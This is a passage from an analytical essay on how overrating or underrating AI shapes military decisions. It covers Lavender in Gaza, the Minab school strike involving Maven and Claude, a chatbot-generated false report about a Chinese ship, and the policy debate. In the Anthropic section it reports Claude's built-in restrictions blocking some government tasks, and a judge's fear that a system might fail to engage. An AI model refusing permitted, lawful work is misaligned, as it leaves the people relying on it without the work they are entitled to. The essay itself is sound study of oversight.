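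The military's wish to keep up the pace of bombing explains the missing checks at least as well as a belief that the machine was infallible. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the new system produced 100 a day, or about 700 times as many. The military turned to Gospel when its prepared targets began to run out. A person familiar with the checks on Lavender thought it acceptable in wartime to halve the work, but said "then they sometimes cut all the work". This person described a shortcut and did not mention any such belief.

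Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. A former legal adviser told the Post that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death to kill a high-level militant. The human rights group Breaking the Silence says that in the Gaza war it accepted about 15 civilian deaths to kill a low-level militant. The military says that it follows the law of armed conflict and that its AI tools have reduced harm to civilians, but it has not published data that would let outsiders check.

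Suppose the military attacks ten people from a list that is 10% wrong, and each strike kills 15 bystanders, the full limit. The strikes kill 151 civilians, including the one person wrongly listed. A perfect list would have saved that person and the 15 people nearby, but the other 135 would still have died. Many real strikes must have killed fewer people. Even so, the example shows that Lavender's errors could account for only a small part of the civilian deaths if commanders routinely accepted such a limit.

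AI still affected the total by making it much easier to find low-level members to attack. A military that had to investigate each one by hand could not have attacked so many, whatever its limit on civilian deaths. To use Lavender this way, commanders only had to think it was good enough and much faster than an analyst, not that it was better.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, and Keating puts the total at more than 150 people, most of them children. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so most of the details come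 from journalists' sources.

The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command system built by the company Palantir. Maven recognises objects in images and combines information from many sources for commanders. During the war it ran Anthropic's Claude, and Summers writes that the combination helped generate and rank targets.

Maven's reputation rests mainly on speed. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people in an Army unit used it to match the work of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also write that Maven made accurate targeting a hundred times faster, but that figure may describe the saving in staff, since 2,000 is a hundred times twenty. In the Iran war, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

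These figures don't measure how often the information was out of date. The United States had once classified the building in Minab as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the warning never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry.

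The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. If so, the images date from about the same time as the analyst's note and may already have shown some of the changes. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand, and its automated replacement is years late.

Old records caused this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners identified the wrong building and their databases did not show where the embassy had moved. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old. If Maven took the naval classification from the database, it could have worked as designed and still recommended a school as a target.

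It is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude recommended the school. The building could have been on a target list for years. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Keating writes that the United States struck about 1,000. If both figures were exact, commanders would have accepted nearly every suggestion, but journalists may have used the same round number for both targets suggested and targets struck.

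Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). That is consistent with what is known about the database, but the company has an interest in avoiding blame, and outsiders cannot see the records that would settle the question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

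The large number of targets made a mistake more likely, even if each entry on the list was very reliable. If 99.9% of the entries are right, a military that strikes 1,000 of them in a day should expect to hit one wrong target. To expect no more mistakes than it would from 100 strikes, it would have to cut the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. That would require better data, which producing targets faster does not provide.

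The rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not measure how long commanders had to consider each one, because the US military's Central Command had reviewed targets before the war. American doctrine also includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Nobody has said publicly whether the military used it for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

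Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Project Maven, said that commanders have no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field that had shrunk over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people for the work. The shortage began before Maven could have persuaded anybody that machines would do the job, but claims that twenty people can replace 2,000 give the military little reason to rebuild the profession.

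Newsweek lists over-reliance on AI among the causes officials have given the press. That may be correct, but nobody has described anyone dropping doubts about the school because of Maven, or a commander skipping a check because the software seemed so good. Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. The pace of the campaign probably made the error harder to catch.

More automation might even have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want software that compares military records with public services such as Google Maps and flags any conflict for a person to review. A simple program could have done this years ago. The US military's slowness in replacing a database from the 1980s shows that it had invested too little in automating one part of targeting while it greatly accelerated another. There is no sign that the delay came from algorithm aversion, with officials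 rejecting the new system as worse than people.

Palantir later changed Maven so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report that Keating cites. How much this helps depends on which intelligence the software can access. Rechecking the same database would have turned up the same naval facility, but a search that included the analyst's note or a recent photograph might have turned up the school.

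### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The warning was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Four people familiar with the incident told CNN that armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and that military aircraft were already in the air.

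The report came from an analyst at the US military's Special Operations Command. The analyst put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with public information and secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its access to secret intercepts in government databases suggests a government system, but the difference may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former official who told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

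The standard report format removed signs that might have made a reader suspicious, such as a chat window or the analyst's original question. It also made the claim look like the product of a process that readers had good reason to respect, even though a chatbot can produce the format in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the contents.

Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation. They called the operation off after learning that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain exactly how they found the error. Somebody may have asked for the original manifest, or a senior officer may have wanted better evidence before boarding a Chinese ship.

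All of this depends on anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to questions and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's, so there is no official confirmation or denial. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second claim is a guess about what China would have done if Americans had boarded the ship.

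Intelligence services can make this mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at the Hoover Institution, told Keating that some intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources or explain how uncertain they are. She said AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

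Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The analyst apparently accepted a wrong answer that a closer look could have exposed, which fits the definition. But nobody has reported what the analyst thought of the chatbot. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts may trust such tools too readily, and that AI has increased the pressure to publish quickly. An analyst under that pressure might send out a chatbot's answer without believing it was better than a careful person's.

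The officers who prepared the boarding are even less likely to have acted on a belief in machine superiority. If they learned about the chatbot only when they re-examined the report, their mistake was trusting a colleague's work. Participants in the drone experiments, by contrast, knew that a robot was advising them.

The ship also received scrutiny from senior people that the school in Minab probably did not. Boarding the ship was a single operation that obviously risked conflict with China, so they had a strong reason to look again. The school was one of about 1,000 targets on the first day of a war and was recorded as an ordinary naval facility. People are less likely to catch an error when its consequences look routine, even if they turn out to be serious.

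US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence services use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions. No single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI output before somebody acts on it, even though the Pentagon is rapidly giving such tools to about three million people. An obvious first step would be to label findings that come from AI. A label would have warned the officers to be careful, although readers who think machines are objective might trust a labelled report more. Attaching the ship's cargo manifest would have been more useful, because anyone who doubted the chatbot's answer could have checked it against the manifest.

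## How the belief shapes decisions to grant autonomy

The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship could call off the operation because the chatbot had only supplied a report. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to decide how far to trust the machine before switching it on, and may have no chance to catch its mistakes afterwards. A person who overrates the weapon may make that decision too lightly. But people also hand decisions to machines they consider mediocre, because the machines are faster or cheaper, or because a rival already has them.

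### What makes the public accept autonomous weapons

Early polls found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons among Americans, but they asked about the weapons without any context. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz added context in two survey experiments. People were much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so.

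Neither reason requires believing that the weapon chooses targets better than a soldier. A clumsy robot still keeps a soldier out of danger, and a rival's programme is worrying even if its weapons don't work well yet.

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka came closer to testing the belief itself. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), they examined three objections to autonomous weapons: that they are prone to accidents, that it is unclear who would answer for a mistake, and that it is undignified for a machine to kill a person. Americans' support for the weapons depended significantly on how error-prone they thought the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. The researchers found limited evidence that concern about dignity affected support.

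Belief about a machine's relative accuracy seems to affect whether people accept it as a weapon. The experiment cannot show whether that belief is correct, since participants had no real weapon to judge. Outside a survey, people would get their accuracy figures from a manufacturer or an army, and could easily overrate the weapon. The public could also make the opposite mistake and reject a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

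Accuracy alone may not persuade people to grant an AI autonomy. Hardly anyone in Quinnipiac's poll wanted to leave medical scans to an AI alone, even a more accurate one.

### What officers and officials think

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, found in a 2023 survey of officers at American war colleges that military professionals can support a weapon without trusting it. This illustrates the gap Lee and See describe between trust and reliance, so an officer's support for more autonomy is poor evidence that the officer thinks highly of the machine.

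Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of the respondents, 87% were current or former government employees. The researchers asked them which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
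|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI never controls nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI never starts military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No lethal attack without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

About 80% of these people expected AI systems to have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain by 2035. If the same people answered all the questions, at least 76% of the whole group expected this and still wanted only humans to decide on nuclear use, and at least 36% expected it and wanted a human to authorise every lethal attack. People can evidently believe that machines will soon match humans without wanting machines to make these decisions.

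The other 44% did not necessarily favour lethal autonomy, since some may have been thinking of missile defence, where waiting for approval can be fatal. Speed was also the group's main military worry, with 62% listing AI pushing decisions beyond the pace of human command among their top three risks.

In written answers, several respondents thought their colleagues overrated AI in some ways and underrated it in others. One said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Many also thought that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is improving. These complaints are compatible, because someone can overrate current systems while underestimating how much better later ones will be. Respondents also worried that the government cannot test AI independently and so has to rely on vendors' claims about what it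 can do.

The survey is evidence of how practitioners see each other, since it did not check anyone's beliefs against a system's performance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, supported the project.

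### The Pentagon's case for speed

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. The Pentagon was comparing two risks, without claiming that AI performs better than soldiers. Someone who thought the technology was mediocre could agree if they expected falling behind China to be worse. But anyone who overrates a system will also underestimate the risks of its imperfect alignment, so the comparison depends partly on beliefs about performance.

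The reasons President Donald Trump gave in June were also mostly about speed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he complained that bureaucracy had slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed it with little regard for human oversight. He made one claim about performance, that AI can protect troops and allow precise operations with less harm to civilians, but only "when adopted appropriately".

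Cost is another reason. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, reports his argument that cheap computing, superintelligence and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost, precise weapons. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Cheap drones can be worth buying even if they miss more often than expensive missiles, because an army can afford many more of them.

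Official documents are weak evidence of what officials privately believe, because hardly anyone would admit to blind faith in a machine in a strategy document. But most of the stated case for autonomy would still hold if everyone involved had a realistic view of AI.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, which people often assume American policy does. A commander who studies the situation and then activates a weapon that picks its own targets might meet the standard. Horowitz, who worked on the update at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements, including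 testing, but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive never explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. The vagueness is useful because a level that suits an anti-missile gun would be reckless for a weapon that targets individual people. But it also means officials who overrate a weapon can sincerely conclude that it needs very little human judgment.

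Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive. There appear to be no public reports that it has done so. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill does not define human judgment either.

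The directive's scope is also in dispute. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, because otherwise the rules focus on the drone and neglect the program that chose its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update to the existing terms. The wider definition would matter for systems like Maven and Lavender, where a person formally approves each strike but may have little time or information with which to refuse.

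### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The public argument about whether AI is ready for fully autonomous weapons began in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence but wrote that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them. It had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and says the Pentagon did not accept.

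In ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denies any interest in developing weapons that operate without human involvement and says the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon did not reply that Claude was reliable enough. The dispute was therefore largely about who should set the limits, and it is not good evidence that Pentagon officials overrated the model.

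When negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

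The majority in Washington also worried about reliability, but feared a different failure. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Restrictions Anthropic trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

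Trump's memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. A model is unreliable by that definition if it refuses a lawful order or attacks the wrong building. Removing Anthropic's restrictions would make refusals less likely but would not reduce the risk of attacking the wrong building.

Neither side published test results for the kind of weapon at issue. A company that says its own product cannot do a job is somewhat credible, because vendors usually gain from claiming the opposite. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It also has a safety reputation to protect and would face much of the blame if its model killed civilians. Anthropic has released stronger models since February, but higher scores in mathematics or freelance work do not show whether the models can tell a soldier from a farmer in combat.

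Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

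### How overrating could start or widen a war

Leaders may start a war because they think a new weapon will win it. The most relevant experimental evidence comes from wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, which involved a cyberattack rather than AI. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider explains that players were on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to calm the crisis or defeat the enemy. They then received a new means of attacking the enemy's nuclear command and communications, with a warning that nobody knew how much it would disrupt or for how long.

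Players routinely overestimated the cyberattack anyway, and Schneider found that their overestimates made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the cyberattack and to attack the enemy's arsenal. Schneider connects this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability. A simpler explanation is that novices did not know what could go wrong.

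The players also badly wanted a way out, and some may have convinced themselves that the cyberattack would work because they had already decided to gamble on it. And they overrated a weapon's effects, whereas belief in machine superiority is about how well a machine judges or performs compared with people. Applying the game to AI is plausible, but only as an analogy.

A small overestimate could matter a great deal in such a crisis. Suppose, hypothetically, that an enemy has 20 nuclear missile launchers and a leader believes that AI has a 99% chance of finding each one in time to destroy it. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the leader will calculate an 82% chance of destroying them all. If the true probability for each launcher is 90%, the chance of destroying them all is only 12%, and on average two will survive to retaliate. The leader could make this catastrophic mistake even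 while being right that AI is better than people at the task, because a system that finds 90% of launchers might well outperform every human analyst.

Overrating the enemy's machines is also dangerous, because a government that thinks a rival's AI will soon be able to find all its launchers may feel it has to attack first. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected AI to reduce that risk. The question did not cover how AI would affect the risk, so misplaced confidence in AI is only one possible reason for their pessimism.

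AI might also advise leaders on whether to fight at all. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers using it to forecast whether a war would succeed or a limited strike would escalate. He admits that people have a dismal record at this. In 2022, for example, many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. But he thinks AI will probably make matters worse, because it will encourage leaders to focus on what they can count, such as tanks and money, and neglect morale and luck. American leaders made this mistake without AI in Vietnam, where they relied on figures such as the number of enemy dead.

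Renic also objects that even an accurate forecast may be too narrow if a leader asks only whether a war can be won. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a computer could have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but that forecast would not have covered how the country collapsed afterward.

His argument is philosophical and does not compare AI forecasts with human ones. A good forecasting system could prevent a war by warning an overconfident leader that the chances of success were poor, but the leader might ignore the warning. Schneider's players accepted a doubtful tool that offered what they wanted, and people who think that way might just as easily dismiss a sound forecast that didn't offer what they wanted.

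Distrust is also a risk. Schneider warns that armed forces will be unable to respond if they trust nothing their AI produces. She expects young personnel to be especially prone to overconfidence, although the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did.

### The argument that human judgment is overrated

Stephen Gerras and Andrew Hill, professors at the US Army War College, think the more dangerous mistake is to overrate people. In the first of three essays, they argue that American policy keeps humans in control on the assumption that human intuition has a lasting advantage over machines. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they say an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to learn from, the expert practises in it repeatedly, and feedback is quick and clear.

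War rarely meets these conditions. It changes constantly, its feedback is late or confusing, and officers who make bad mistakes may die before they can learn from them. Gerras and Hill also cite research by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which even crude statistical formulas matched or beat the judgments of clinical psychologists and other professionals. They conclude that human superiority in war is a hypothesis, which researchers should test by trying to build machines that do better.

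The premise about policy is doubtful because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack. The points about intuition are much stronger, but they mainly show that human accuracy, *h* in the earlier arithmetic, may be lower than officers think. Whether a machine's accuracy, *m*, is higher is a separate question, and the same conditions make it hard to answer. If people in war get too little regular experience and feedback to learn from, engineers also get too little to train a machine or measure its errors. Meehl could compare formulas with experts because he could check their predictions against what happened.

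In the final essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that human approval will be unrealistic even if people keep some advantage, because future battles will require decisions faster than people can make them. They expect people who must approve each decision to become a bottleneck and start taking risky shortcuts, which will undermine the system they are supposed to be checking. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary who rode in the AI-flown F-16, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

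The 20-second reviews that officers described in Gaza support the claim about shortcuts, but they don't show that the speed was unavoidable. A ship's crew has to respond to an incoming missile within seconds, whereas Israel didn't have to attack low-level militants at home that quickly. For planned strikes, a commander can often remove the bottleneck by approving fewer targets, though some may escape if they are real and likely to move.

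Hill and Gerras want machines tested against human experts in simulations of complex, uncertain battles before anyone trusts them, and they want the machines to be "better than the best". That standard is demanding, but KataGo's defeats showed that the tests would also need opponents who search for the machine's blind spots.

They are also less neutral about the result than their talk of testing suggests. They write that developers should assume AI will inevitably surpass human decision-making in war. They would accept failure only after an effort they think would probably take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. They believe in machine superiority before the evidence supports it, and that belief would be hard to refute. It may still prove correct, as several bold forecasts about AI have.

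### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the political scientist Jon Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb reach nearly the opposite conclusion without assuming that machines are inaccurate. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information from available data. A decision also needs judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. Easier prediction makes good judgment more valuable, they argue, because there are more predictions to act on and somebody has to know what to do with them.

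Prediction works best where data are plentiful and people agree on what they want. Businesses often have both, and Lindsay stresses in later work that institutions provide them. A bank's software can learn to spot fraud because customers, courts and regulators broadly agree on what a valid payment is. In war, the enemy tries to corrupt the data, and commanders may disagree about the goal. Lindsay and Goldfarb therefore expect AI to be more useful for well-defined work such as logistics than for strategy or command.

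Lavender illustrates the distinction between prediction and judgment. Its score predicted whether a person belonged to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Commanders had to judge how many bystanders a strike was allowed to kill, and even perfect predictions of membership would not have helped them set that number.

The premise that AI only predicts is now the weakest, because current agents can plan and carry out long projects and weigh competing aims when asked. They can probably imitate a commander's past judgments quite well. But being able to produce an answer about how many civilian deaths are acceptable does not give a machine the authority to decide the matter, and neither would greater accuracy. Yet an army can delegate such judgments without noticing, because every automated target list has them built in.

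### Delegating to a machine nobody thinks is better

Speed alone can justify delegation, even to a less accurate machine. Suppose a crew has time to judge an incoming missile in only a share *q* of cases, and judges correctly with probability *h* when it does. If a late decision is as bad as a wrong one, the crew succeeds with probability *qh*, and it should hand over to a machine whenever the machine's success rate, *m*, is greater than *qh*. With *h* at 95%, *q* at 80% and *m* at 85%, the crew succeeds in 76% of cases and the machine in 85%. The crew would do better than the machine only if it had time in more than about 89% of cases.

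This is roughly why the US Army put Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The rule works badly for a list of suspected militants, because delay then usually does much less harm than killing the wrong person. It also doesn't account for the risk to friendly aircraft, which sometimes made Patriot's speed disastrous.

Rivalry can have the same effect. Two countries may both prefer to keep people in charge, but if each fears being the slower side in a war, each may automate whatever the other does, even if both think their machines make worse decisions than their officers. Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to reason this way. They add that both countries have shrinking working-age populations and that authoritarian rulers may prefer machines because soldiers can rebel, which is a reason to value a machine's obedience more than its intelligence.

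So a grant of autonomy is not always a sign of overrating. But beliefs still matter under rivalry, because each side has to estimate how much autonomy would help the other. If both overrate the machines, they can race for an advantage that hardly exists. Alarm about a rival's AI spreads easily, as the reception of Kania's report on China showed, and few people in either country can check whether it is justified.

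### Safeguards and who carries them out

Several safeguards are meant to make trust in AI match its performance. Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They should also test systems for clearly defined uses and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. It is not legally binding and has no inspectors. The training is sensible, although the nine-country aircraft study suggests that a short course could backfire.

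On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. A requirement for human control would limit delegation whatever people believed about the machines, but it would not by itself help the person in control know when a machine was wrong.

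In the United States, much of this work falls to a small office. The Pentagon calls its approach Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the approach's aims. One is to build trust and overcome hesitancy so that the armed forces adopt AI faster. Building trust this way would improve calibration among officers who trust good systems too little, but worsen it among those who already trust bad ones too much. The approach also includes testing and monitoring, which could correct both mistakes if there were enough people to do them.

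Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, when the Pentagon had 378 recorded uses of AI. Officials said the vacancies were unlikely to be filled during a reorganisation. Individual services do much of the work themselves, so the division does not have to examine every system, but three people cannot give much help with 378 uses. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

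The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Teams are supposed to look for risks, so this is not bad news in itself, and the four that reported none may have looked less hard. More troubling, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles. Those principles come from a memo, which does not have the force of a formal instruction. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

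Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Testing before deployment cannot replace this monitoring, because a system's accuracy can change with conditions in the war, as Lavender's probably did. Without monitoring, users would have only old test results for judging how far to trust the system.
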